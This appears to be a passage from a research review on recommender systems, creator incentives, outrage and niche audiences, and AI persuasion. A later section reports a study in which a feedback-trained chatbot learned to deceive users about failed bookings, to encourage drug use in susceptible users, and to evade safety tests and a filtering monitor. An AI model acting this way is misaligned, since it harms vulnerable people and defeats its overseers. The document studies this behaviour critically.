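Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, replaced the perfect ranker with one that leaves something to chance. The probability that user c sees item i, out of all the items s, is

$$p_i(c) = \frac{e^{\langle c, s_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\langle c, s_j\rangle/\tau}}$$

Here ⟨c, s⟩ is the dot product, and the temperature τ sets how random the ranking is. In the earlier retrieval example, the engineer's dot product was 0.83 with the page 14 post and 0.36 with the death-trap post. The engineer would see the page 14 post 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 62% of the time at a temperature of 1.

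Creators in this model want as many people as possible to see their content. At high temperatures, they all do about as well as they can by writing for the average user. At low temperatures, they seek and defend niches, often by placing their content between a group of users and the nearest rival. Hron and colleagues tested this with user vectors learned from MovieLens and from the music site LastFM. At a temperature of 1, creators had already crowded together, whether there were 10 or 100.

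Showing some items at random can discourage creators from writing for a specific audience, which is surprising because platforms often do it partly to give unfamiliar content a chance. A creator who writes for engineers depends on reaching engineers. If the ranker sends the post to nurses instead, the creator might as well write something nurses will read.

*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) used the same ranking formula but rewarded creators for total engagement. Its model includes both ways of scoring, at opposite extremes of the temperature setting. When the temperature is very high, each user is equally likely to see any post, so a creator's reward is proportional to a panel average. When it is close to zero, each user sees the post that matches them best.

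With MovieLens data and 100 creators, high temperatures led creators to make the same kind of content. They began to specialise at a temperature of about 10 and specialised most at 0.01, the lowest setting. On artificial data where some interests were much less popular than others, specialisation began at a lower temperature. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the least popular interests may not have been worth serving.

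In a simplified version, each user has one interest and the ranker shows posts in proportion to how well they match it. Creators then divide roughly in proportion to audience size, so about a tenth of them serve an interest shared by a tenth of users. As with Steiner's stations, an interest shared by one user in a thousand is served only if the platform has about a thousand creators. Large platforms have far more than that, but the ranker still has to identify the users who share the interest.

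Tastes can also change in response to the feed. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models users who drift towards content they like and creators who drift towards users who like them. If every creator always has some chance of reaching every user, users and creators all eventually gather in at most two clusters with opposite tastes. If the ranker considers only each user's ten best-matched creators out of a hundred, ten clusters can persist. The proof doesn't show how long users and creators take to gather, so the effect may matter little over a few months.

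In all three models, leaving more to chance seems to favour broader content or fewer kinds of it. Because the models share much of their mathematics, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. They also don't establish which temperature describes a real platform. At a temperature of 1 on MovieLens data, creators crowd together in Hron and colleagues' model but specialise in Acharya and colleagues' model.

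### Clickbait and quality

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled something closer to sensational content. Their creators choose how much to invest in quality and how far to use gaming tricks, which raise engagement but make the experience worse for the user. Misleading headlines and offensive language are examples. In one version of the model,

$$\text{engagement} = q + g \qquad\qquad \text{value to the user} = q - \frac{g}{t} + \alpha$$

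where q is quality, g is the amount of trickery, t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is the value of a post with neither. The platform shows each user the most engaging post that still has a value of at least zero to them, because otherwise the user would leave.

Tricks take creators less effort than quality, so a creator competing for a user adds tricks and then just enough quality to keep that user. If t is 2 and α is 1, a post with 4 units of trickery needs 1 unit of quality, and a post with 6 needs 2. Quality and tricks therefore rise together among posts aimed at users with the same tolerance, so a carefully reported story might well carry the death-trap headline.

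Immorlica and colleagues checked this prediction against a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their own feeds. They measured quality by a tweet's number of likes and tricks by readers' ratings of the author's anger. In the engagement-ranked feeds, the correlation between the two measures was positive but weak, at 0.13 overall, 0.09 for political tweets and 0.05 for others. In the chronological feeds, it was 0.14 for political tweets and effectively zero for the rest.

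Likes are a poor measure of quality here because they are themselves a form of engagement. In the check, angrier tweets tended to have slightly more likes. This fits the model, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that anger attracts likes even when angry tweets are no better than calm ones.

Users in this model differ only in their tolerance for tricks, not in the topics they prefer, so creators can specialise only by tolerance level. If the levels are far enough apart, each creator has to choose one group to aim at. A creator who can win only a small share of users invests little in quality, so quality falls towards zero as the number of groups grows.

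This complicates the claim that generic audiences overstate the reward for sensational posts. Suppose nine users have a tolerance of 1, one has a tolerance of 5, α is 1, and posts have no quality. A post with 1 unit of trickery keeps all ten users and averages 1 unit of engagement. A post with 5 units keeps only the tolerant user, so it averages 0.5 across the panel and loses to the milder post. A matched feed shows the extreme post to the tolerant user, who gives it 5 units of engagement. Immorlica and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their assumptions. Mild sensationalism may have broad appeal while extreme sensationalism is a niche taste, so a panel could understate the reward for the extreme kind.

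### Choosing a niche and a level of outrage

None of these models lets a creator choose both an audience with particular interests and a degree of sensationalism. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) comes close because its content varies in both ideology and toxicity, but its basic model treats toxicity as part of a user's type rather than something the user sets for each post. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) combines quality, quantity, specialty and everything else about a creator's content in a single number, so it can't distinguish a niche post from a broad one.

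Real publishers seem to vary both the slant and the emotional tone of their headlines. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, compared the print and online headlines of major American newspapers and found the online ones more ideologically slanted and more emotional. After Facebook announced a major change to its algorithm, the slant of online headlines moved back towards that of print.

A combined model would probably produce tailored outrage like that in the worked example. If tricks take less effort than quality in every niche, a creator who writes for engineers still has a reason to use as many tricks as engineers will tolerate. This is a conjecture, and it could be wrong if readers in some niches have little patience for tricks. Engineers who care about welds, for example, may stop reading someone who exaggerates.

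### When another version costs almost nothing

Language models make it easier to write for more than one audience, because a creator can now write about the bridge once and ask for a second version for a different one. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) assumes that people find each further piece harder to produce, while producing another piece with AI takes negligible resources.

In the example of engineers and commuters at a right angle, if the second version costs a fraction k of the first, the pair costs 1 + k. The combined post costs 1.41 even when β is 1, a case in which creators in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model need never specialise, so two versions cost less whenever k is below 0.41. If the groups are only 30° apart, the combined post costs 3.5% more than a post for one group, so k must be below 0.035. A person rewriting a post by hand would rarely manage that, but a language model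 easily could. This comparison leaves out how rivals would respond and assumes that the ranker sends each version to the right group.

Cheap writing may also change the shape of the cost curve. A language model can write a post close to its best for very little money, but spending more won't make that model much better. Costs that stay near zero up to a limit and then become prohibitive correspond to a very large β, which exceeds the threshold for any two groups whose tastes differ at all. Ye and Steinhardt's marketing agents work under roughly these conditions, since better posts earn them more votes without costing more to write. The comparison is loose, because Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that the extreme case behaves differently from any finite β.

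*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In that model, AI content costs nothing, but creators can't control it. Each piece is a random draw from what the AI tends to produce, so some parts of the platform fill up with AI content while some niches get too little.

The disagreement comes from the assumption about steering AI output, which Chaimanowong argues takes effort. That effort may be substantial for video or music, but for a short post it can be as little as naming the audience in the prompt. However, a model asked to write for bridge engineers may produce a stereotype of what engineers like. Even with detailed profiles, Bhattacharyya and colleagues' simulated customers predicted engagement only about as well as a model with no persona.

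If AI content does neglect niches, creators can earn more by serving them. In Chaimanowong's model, a post's revenue is proportional to (p/q)^α, where p is the share of users with a given taste, q is the amount of content that suits it, and α is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α in the clickbait model). Suppose α is 0.5, a niche has half as much content as its share of users, and a crowded segment has twice as much as its share. A post in the niche then earns twice as much as one in the crowded segment. As in the example with ten communities, a panel average would miss this difference.

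Mass-produced content also competes for the trial audiences that new posts depend on. A simple model in *After One-Click Video* (2026) gives a platform a fixed number of trial viewings to share among new videos. When the number of new videos triples, and all the added ones are mass-produced to do just enough to pass the trial, good videos make up only about 7% of the top recommendations.

Niche posts may do worse even if nobody games the trial. In the earlier example, the page 14 post would get ten likes on average from a fairly well-matched trial audience of 200. If ten times as many posts shared the same number of trial viewings, each would have an audience of 20. The page 14 post would then get one like on average, and in more than a third of such trials it would get none.

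## Evidence from real platforms on sensational and niche content

Readers' responses were assumptions in the models and the worked example. Several large experiments have measured how people respond to negative or unusual content and what rankers then show them. Most include a shared audience or a personalised feed but not both, so they provide only partial evidence on whether a shared audience exaggerates the reward for sensational posts.

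### Headline tests with a shared audience

The Upworthy archive of headline tests, which Jung and An used on simulated readers, provides the closest match to a generic audience of real people, because Upworthy split its visitors at random. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, in which 53,699 headlines were shown about 205 million times and received 2.8 million clicks.

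The researchers counted negative words such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or 32 more clicks per 100,000 showings.

Real visitors therefore lean only slightly towards negative headlines. Suppose twenty readers each chose between two headlines that differed by one negative word, in proportion to their chances of clicking on each. The more negative headline would win about 52% of such contests. In the earlier illustration, where each simulated reader picked the more alarming post 55% of the time, that post won 67% of contests.

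The kind of negativity also matters. Sad words raised the click-through rate, words associated with fear lowered it, and angry words had no clear effect, although Robertson and colleagues had predicted that all three would raise it. Moral language also lowered clicks, by more than negative language raised them. But an exploratory analysis of mixed emotions linked outrage and disapproval to more clicks. The tests are good evidence that a shared audience rewards negative wording, but much weaker evidence that it rewards a post like the one about the death trap.

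Robertson and colleagues suggest this may be because clicking is private and sharing is public. People may share an angry post to show which side they are on, even if anger doesn't make them more likely to read an article. An experiment that scores posts by shares could therefore reward anger more than one that scores them by clicks, even with the same audience.

The Upworthy archive can't show whether any headline appealed to a niche, because it contains only the total clicks for each headline. A rate of 2% could mean that every visitor had a 2% chance of clicking, or that a tenth of visitors had a 20% chance and the rest had none. Visitors also saw only preselected headlines, because the site's editors often had to write 25 for an article and tested only the most promising.

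### Anger in Twitter's personalised feed

Twitter's personalised ranker promoted outrage, even though personalisation could let a ranker fill each feed with the user's own interests instead, such as welding or parrots. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and recorded the first ten tweets in each person's personalised feed. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. The users then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

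The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A value of 0.47 means the personalised feed's average rating was higher by nearly half the typical spread of ratings in the chronological feed.

| Rating | Personalised feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
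| Hostility towards an opposing political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' anger, partisanship and hostility pointed the same way as the users' ratings.

Twitter's ranker is evidence against the idea that personalised matching removes the reward for outrage. It had each user's history and could have selected calm posts on the user's favourite subjects, but it selected angrier tweets than the same user would have seen in chronological order, and so gave their authors more exposure. Users said they wanted the ranker's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, but people may reply to tweets they would rather not have seen.

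Some of this hostility was probably tailored. Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had for that user. These were less angry and hostile than the tweets in the personalised feed, but hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. So people seem to object to some outrage and welcome the rest, much as the engineers in the worked example might welcome a post that blamed the city council.

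The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall, and ten tweets cover only the start of a visit. Neither limitation seems likely to reverse such a large difference in anger.

### Why a chronological feed isn't a generic audience

The audit compared two ways of choosing tweets for the same person. Neither of them is a generic audience, for two reasons.

First, a chronological feed already matches posts to readers, because people choose which accounts to follow. The bridge inspector's 300 followers chose to see the inspector's posts, while the members of a panel did not.

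Second, a chronological feed puts the newest posts at the top, regardless of their appeal. A feed based on a generic audience would show everyone the posts with the highest average scores, and those posts might be even angrier than the ones Twitter's ranker chose.

Either part of the engagement rate in the covariance formula could explain the result. Angry tweets may have done well on Twitter because they appealed to almost everyone, in which case they would have done well with a panel too, or because each one reached the political group that would enjoy it. The audit shows that angry tweets do well with personalised matching, but it can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show whether the tweets would get more or less engagement from a shared audience.

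The audit and the Upworthy tests also differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to show that matching makes anger more rewarding. Angry words had no clear effect at Upworthy, while anger stood out on Twitter. But Upworthy measured clicks on headlines between 2013 and 2015, and Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement with tweets in 2023.

### Randomised feeds on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to either the personalised or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, some also ran a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

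Switching from the chronological feed to the personalised one raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching the other way lowered it by 0.06, but that change could be due to chance.

The median post in the personalised feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Some kinds of account also gained places in the personalised feed, while others lost them.

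| Type of account | Share of posts, chronological feed | Share of posts, personalised feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The personalised feed was full of posts that thousands of people had already liked, but this is weaker evidence against niche posts than it first appears. Part of the gap must come from timing, because a chronological feed starts with the newest posts, which have had little time to collect likes. Some of the likes also came from people who saw a post only because the ranker had already recommended it. On a platform as large as X, 933 likes is a small number, so a post that the median user of a specialist group would recognise could still get that many.

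Gauthier and colleagues didn't measure how angry or exaggerated the posts were. A shift from news organisations to activists might make a feed more sensational, but it might also bring in many sober posts about a cause. The evidence of political matching is clearer, because the ranker promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly, both for Democrats and for the combined group of Republicans and independents. Compared with the chronological feed, it also raised the conservative share of both groups' political posts, which looks more like a general tilt than matching.

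Gauthier and colleagues mention another independent experiment on X, in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts with partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. This changed how users felt about the opposing party. That result shows how hostile posts affect readers, not how much engagement such posts get, and both groups' feeds were still based on X's personalised ranking.

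### A feed for the average user

An experiment in India comes closest to comparing a matched feed with a generic one. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a TikTok-like platform with about 200 million users, which the paper calls TipTop. From February 2023, the platform switched off personalisation for about two million randomly chosen users and kept about six million others on the usual feed. Kalra analysed 231,814 users across the two groups, all active users of the Hindi version.

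TipTop's ranker, like X's retrieval step, represents each user's tastes as a vector. For the treated users, the platform replaced this vector with a random one close to the average of all users' vectors. They therefore saw posts that suited roughly the average user, although Kalra describes their new feed as random. This amounts to ranking posts by a panel average, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, so the feed was approximately what a generic audience would have chosen, with some noise.

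Kalra used a Google tool to find toxic posts, meaning rude or disrespectful ones that might drive people out of a discussion. The next table shows how many such posts users saw in a month, with the sample split into fifths by how much of each user's feed was toxic before the experiment.

| Users | Personalised feed | Feed for roughly the average user |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 19 | 14 |
| Fifth with the most toxic feeds before | 38 | about 19 |
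| Fifth with the least toxic feeds before | 10 | 13 |

Personalisation reduced toxic posts for people who had seen few of them and increased them for people who had seen many, and the increase was much larger. Without personalisation, people spent 35% less time on the app and saw 14% fewer posts of all kinds. They saw 27% fewer toxic posts, so lower use explains only about half of that drop.

For a creator who wants exposure or total engagement, toxic posts did better on the personalised feed. Users without personalisation shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but their engagement rate was higher, as they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post once they had seen it.

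This is the reverse of the worked example, where matching raised the page 14 post's rate. Kalra concludes that people keep seeking out what they like, even when the feed offers less of it. A simpler explanation may be that a user who sees 38 toxic posts shares only the best few, and shares a larger fraction when shown only 19. The worked example couldn't show this because each user had a single slot. On a real feed, a ranker may keep sending similar posts to an eager audience until each post gets a smaller response.

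Which of the two claims about generic audiences this result supports depends on how toxic posts are classified. If they count as broadly sensational, the result goes against the first claim, because they earned more in total with matching than without it. But Kalra's main concern is posts that attack India's Muslim minority, which appeal to readers as members of a group. For those posts, the result supports the second claim, that a generic audience understates the reward for tailored content. The toxic category includes both kinds of post. It also includes many mild posts, because Kalra counted anything that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

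The experiment involved only about 1% of users, so creators had no reason to change what they made. The results therefore describe how the two feeds distributed the same supply of posts, not what a writer would learn from either feed.

### Children with unusual tastes

Better evidence on harmless niches comes from Freadom, an app that helps Indian children learn to read English. Editors normally chose the stories in its "Recommended Story" section, and every child in a school grade started with the same selection. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-week trial that replaced these choices with personalised ones for about half of the children, chosen at random. The trial randomised 7,750 users, of whom 3,023 opened the app during the two weeks.

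A child's engagement score went up by 1 for finishing a story, 0.5 for starting one and 0.3 for looking at its description. Personalisation raised the average score in the personalised section by 60%, from 0.28 to 0.45. Total engagement across the whole app rose by 14%, so the gain didn't come only from children switching from other sections.

Nearly all of the gain went to children with niche tastes. Agrawal and colleagues counted children as niche if most of the stories they chose before the trial were outside the most popular quarter.

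| Children | Gain in engagement score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Niche tastes | 0.334 | 0.089 |
| Popular tastes | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| Niche tastes, heavy users | 0.508 | 0.132 |
| Popular tastes, heavy users | −0.023 | 0.122 |

The comparison among heavy users tests whether children turned to obscure stories only because they had read all the popular ones. If so, heavy users with popular tastes should have gained as well. The result also makes it less likely that the new system did better just because data was a better guide than the editors' judgment, since that should have helped children with popular tastes too.

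Personalisation didn't require very obscure stories. Agrawal and colleagues ranked stories by how often the app showed them. In the personalised group, the average story shown to a child with niche tastes ranked 379th, compared with 343rd for other children. The personalised group also engaged more with some of the most widely shown stories. A ranker can apparently serve unusual tastes partly by matching children with popular stories that suit them.

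The researchers' preliminary tests show that the predictable part of personal taste can be small. They compared three ways of predicting a child's engagement with a story. Guessing the overall average every time gave a mean squared error of 0.1309. Accounting for each story's popularity and each child's general level of activity reduced the error to 0.1022, and adding personal tastes reduced it to 0.0962, which was about a sixth of the total improvement. Small differences in prediction may still matter a lot, because the app shows a child only the top fifteen of about 2,200 stories.

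As on TipTop, personalisation affected total and average engagement differently. It had no detectable effect on average engagement per story, but children in the personalised group looked at more stories in each session, and the later ones usually got a weaker response. If experimenters had rewarded a writer by the engagement rate alone, they would have seen almost no benefit from matching.

The trial provides no evidence about sensational content, because editors and educational publishers had approved every story. It also included only children with at least sixty earlier interactions, since the ranker needed data to learn from. Even so, Agrawal and colleagues provide the most direct support for the idea that showing everyone the same selection underserves niche tastes.

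### Small audiences for extreme content

False and extreme posts also have niche audiences. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of who sees such posts. In each study, a small share of people accounted for most of the exposure.

| Content | Share of people | Their share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter around the 2016 US election | 1% | 80% |
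| Tweets from Russian influence accounts | 1% | 70% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content in the United States, 2016–2019 | under 1% | 85% |
| Extremist YouTube channels, July to December 2020 | 6.3% | 79.8% |

A news report on the YouTube study, *Study suggests most people watching extremist videos on YouTube already* (2023), puts the group at 1.7% of viewers instead of 6.3%, but the audience is small either way. Heavy users see more of everything, so some concentration would occur with any content, but that alone is unlikely to explain how 1% of people could account for 80% of exposure.

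A random panel of twenty can easily miss such an audience. If 6.3% of people belong to it, the panel has a 27% chance of including none of them. If only 1.7% do, the chance is 71%. Even if the panel included one or two enthusiasts, the majority would outvote them. A generic audience would therefore give extremist videos a much lower score than their regular viewers would.

It doesn't follow that rankers reward these videos. The YouTube figures come from *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022), which used browsing records from 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. The viewers tended to be people who had expressed strong resentment about race and gender in earlier surveys. Many subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites. The study looked at extremist channels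 and "alternative" ones, its term for channels that promote discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Among people who subscribed to neither kind, only 3% watched a video from either because YouTube had recommended it.

Other studies of YouTube had similar results. Budak and colleagues describe one in which automated accounts copied real people's viewing histories and then followed YouTube's recommendations. The accounts ended up watching videos that were less partisan than those the people had watched. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, automated accounts with very right-wing histories followed a trail of recommendations, and the videos' average slant rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. For very left-wing accounts, it moved from −0.75 to −0.79.

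But YouTube had changed its ranker in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, so Chen and colleagues observed a ranker that already limited such videos. An unrestricted ranker might have found many more people willing to watch them. The same caution applies to a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that Budak and colleagues discuss. In that experiment, the personalised feed showed people more posts from politically like-minded sources than a chronological feed did, but fewer from untrustworthy sources.

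### Following an account is partly the ranker's doing

These findings may not fully separate the ranker's influence from people's own choices, such as subscribing to a channel or following an account on X. People often discover an account because a ranker has shown it to them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* makes this point about extremist channels, which subscribers may have first found through a recommendation.

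Gauthier and colleagues measured this effect on X. People who switched from the chronological feed to the personalised one became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 60% higher than in those of people who had never switched. Switching from the personalised feed to the chronological one made no significant difference to the accounts people followed.

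This also complicates the comparison between Twitter's two feeds. If users had followed angry accounts because the ranker recommended them, the chronological feed already reflected some of the ranker's influence. The gap Milli and colleagues measured would then understate how much the ranker had favoured anger over the years.

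## Content tailored to identity or vulnerability

A ranker can only choose among posts that already exist, but a language model can write new ones for a particular kind of reader. Given information about the reader, it can adapt the text. For a nurse who drives over the bridge to night shifts, for example, it might write about leaving home forty minutes earlier. Without that information, it can write and post ten versions for ten kinds of people, and the ranker can then match each one to an audience.

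Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used an algorithm to match people with adverts. Each participant saw one of five adverts attacking Joe Biden, none of which was rewritten for individual viewers. Some participants saw an advert chosen at random, and the study used their answers to train a model to predict how each advert would affect a given person's opinion of Biden.

A fixed panel gives a writer little reason to tailor content to identity or vulnerability, especially under a majority vote. The incentive is stronger for a chatbot, because it talks to one person at a time and that person alone judges the reply.

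### A chatbot that singled out 2% of its users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In their main setting, the chatbot plays a therapist. Each conversation begins with notes about an invented user's job, history and character, then a message from the user describing a problem such as gambling or drug use.

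A second copy of the model played the user and rated the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

At first, every simulated user gave high ratings to replies that supported what they already wanted to do. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft. In another setting, it told users that a failed booking had gone through. In a third, it inferred users' politics from their questions and agreed with their views, however extreme, which is a simple form of identity-tailored content.

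Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users more sensible, so that only 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement. The notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This earns it higher ratings, because a harmful reply to one user doesn't lower the ratings it gets from the others.

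In a run where 10% of users were susceptible, one susceptible user was a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was struggling to stay awake at work. The chatbot told him to take a small dose. When the researchers gave users an independent character instead, the chatbot behaved well.

The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, half of the users were susceptible, and the only difference in the notes was that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

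In another variant, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users, who would reward such replies, and in 20% of conversations with other users.

### Why the safety scores missed it

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through publicly available safety tests. Some check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question, or its opinion of a poem, to please the user. Another measures how toxic the model's text is when it finishes sentences. Even the chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training, and those trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference.

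Testers can miss harm to susceptible users partly because they average results across all users. Suppose a tester samples 1,000 conversations from the population the chatbot trained on. About 20 will involve susceptible users, so even if the chatbot harms all of them, the overall rate of harmful replies is only 2%, which the tester could easily mistake for noise.

The public tests were even less likely to detect the problem, because their questions didn't describe a susceptible user, such as a lonely gambler who trusts the chatbot completely. Nothing in them prompted the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those in training, but usually only the developer has them.

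Attempts to fix the problem sometimes made it harder to detect. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the chatbot's results on public tests, but it remained almost as harmful in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking. For example, it might ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise this as manipulation, even though it was told that users couldn't see the error messages and that hiding an error was deceptive.

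The researchers decided in advance that some simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can find such users but doesn't measure how common they are. No real users took part, and the largest model they tested, Gemma-2-27B, is small by current standards. They argue that the result matters as long as a few real users reward harmful encouragement, which seems a modest assumption.

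*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about measuring and detecting manipulation that targets the vulnerabilities of AI assistants' users. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) looks beyond deception to persuasion that distorts or coerces.

### From a chatbot to a feed

Williams and colleagues studied chatbots, and their result may not carry over to social media posts. Their chatbot reads notes about the user before it writes, whereas someone who posts on X writes one text for everyone who sees it.

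They draw a similar contrast in discussing the annotators whom AI developers pay to rate replies. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general. El and Zou's writer is in the same position. If 2% of readers would welcome a post that encourages gambling, a random panel of twenty would probably include none of them, just as it could miss the audience for extremist videos.

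On a platform with fifty million users, 2% is a million people. A writer could post a sober version and an encouraging one, and the ranker might match each to its audience if susceptible people leave some trace in their history. The favourite-colour variant suggests that almost any trace would be enough. This is conjecture, and reports and blocks could limit the spread of the more blatant versions.

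Posts are easier to inspect than a chatbot's private replies because everyone who sees a post sees the same text. But an average over all of a model's posts could still hide the few harmful ones, and a post can look harmless to anyone outside its intended audience. For example, "Your luck is due to turn" means little to most people but could harm someone who has just lost a month's wages gambling.

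### Does tailoring change minds?

Several studies have tested whether tailoring makes political messages more persuasive, usually by asking people how far they agree with a policy. In 2022, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested video ads on more than 23,000 people, then used the results to choose which ads to show to some of another group of about 5,000, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages in real time in an experiment with 8,587 people. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two similar experiments, on immigration and on teachers' politics, with about 1,800 people in each.

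Other researchers let participants respond. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or each other. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models.

The table compares the results. "Points" are percentage points on a scale of agreement.

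| Experiment | What people saw | What the tailoring used | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | A video ad | One to four traits | The best single ad for everyone | About 70% more persuasive |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | A message of about 200 words | One to nine traits | An untailored message | 4.8 points with tailoring, 6.2 without (not significant) |
| Argyle and colleagues | A single message | Survey answers | A generic message | No clear difference |
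| Salvi and colleagues | A ten-minute debate | Six traits | GPT-4 without the traits | 49% higher odds of agreement (not significant) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A conversation | Prior opinion and reasons, sometimes also nine traits | The same approach without this information | 0.43 points more persuasive |

Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of agreement by 81.2% relative to human opponents. The table omits this figure, the best known from this research, because it combines the effect of tailoring with GPT-4's general debating skill, which may be considerable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models wrote better donation appeals than people did, across levels of personalisation.

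Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with the personal information than without it. They withdrew that claim in their *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. With only 150 debates in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether the personal information helped. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited 81.2% as the benefit of personalisation.

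### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion about tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts also showed some people messages tailored to the wrong traits, such as a message for an elderly conservative sent to a young liberal. On support for NATO, the untailored message moved opinion by 8.4 points, significantly more than correctly tailored messages (5.6 points) or wrongly tailored ones (1.0). Comparing only the correctly and wrongly tailored messages would have suggested a large benefit from tailoring.

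Studies of personality often compare matched messages with mismatched ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports small but consistent benefits across four studies. Its simulation suggests that tailoring ads to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, compared with a typical mismatch. That figure is based on people's ratings of how persuasive the ads were, not on measured changes in opinion. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found effects on attitudes and intentions when ChatGPT matched messages to psychological traits. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that some benefit remained even after people saw a warning.

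The studies also differ in what they based their targeting on. Tappin and colleagues had measured how thousands of real people responded to each ad. GPT-4 had to guess from a description, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have relied on stereotypes or reduced a group's varied opinions to the most common one. This would resemble persona collapse, except that the model would be writing for a simplified reader rather than playing one.

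People may not guess much better. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaigners struggle to set aside their own reaction to an ad when judging how it will affect people unlike themselves. This favours making several versions and observing who responds, as a ranker does.

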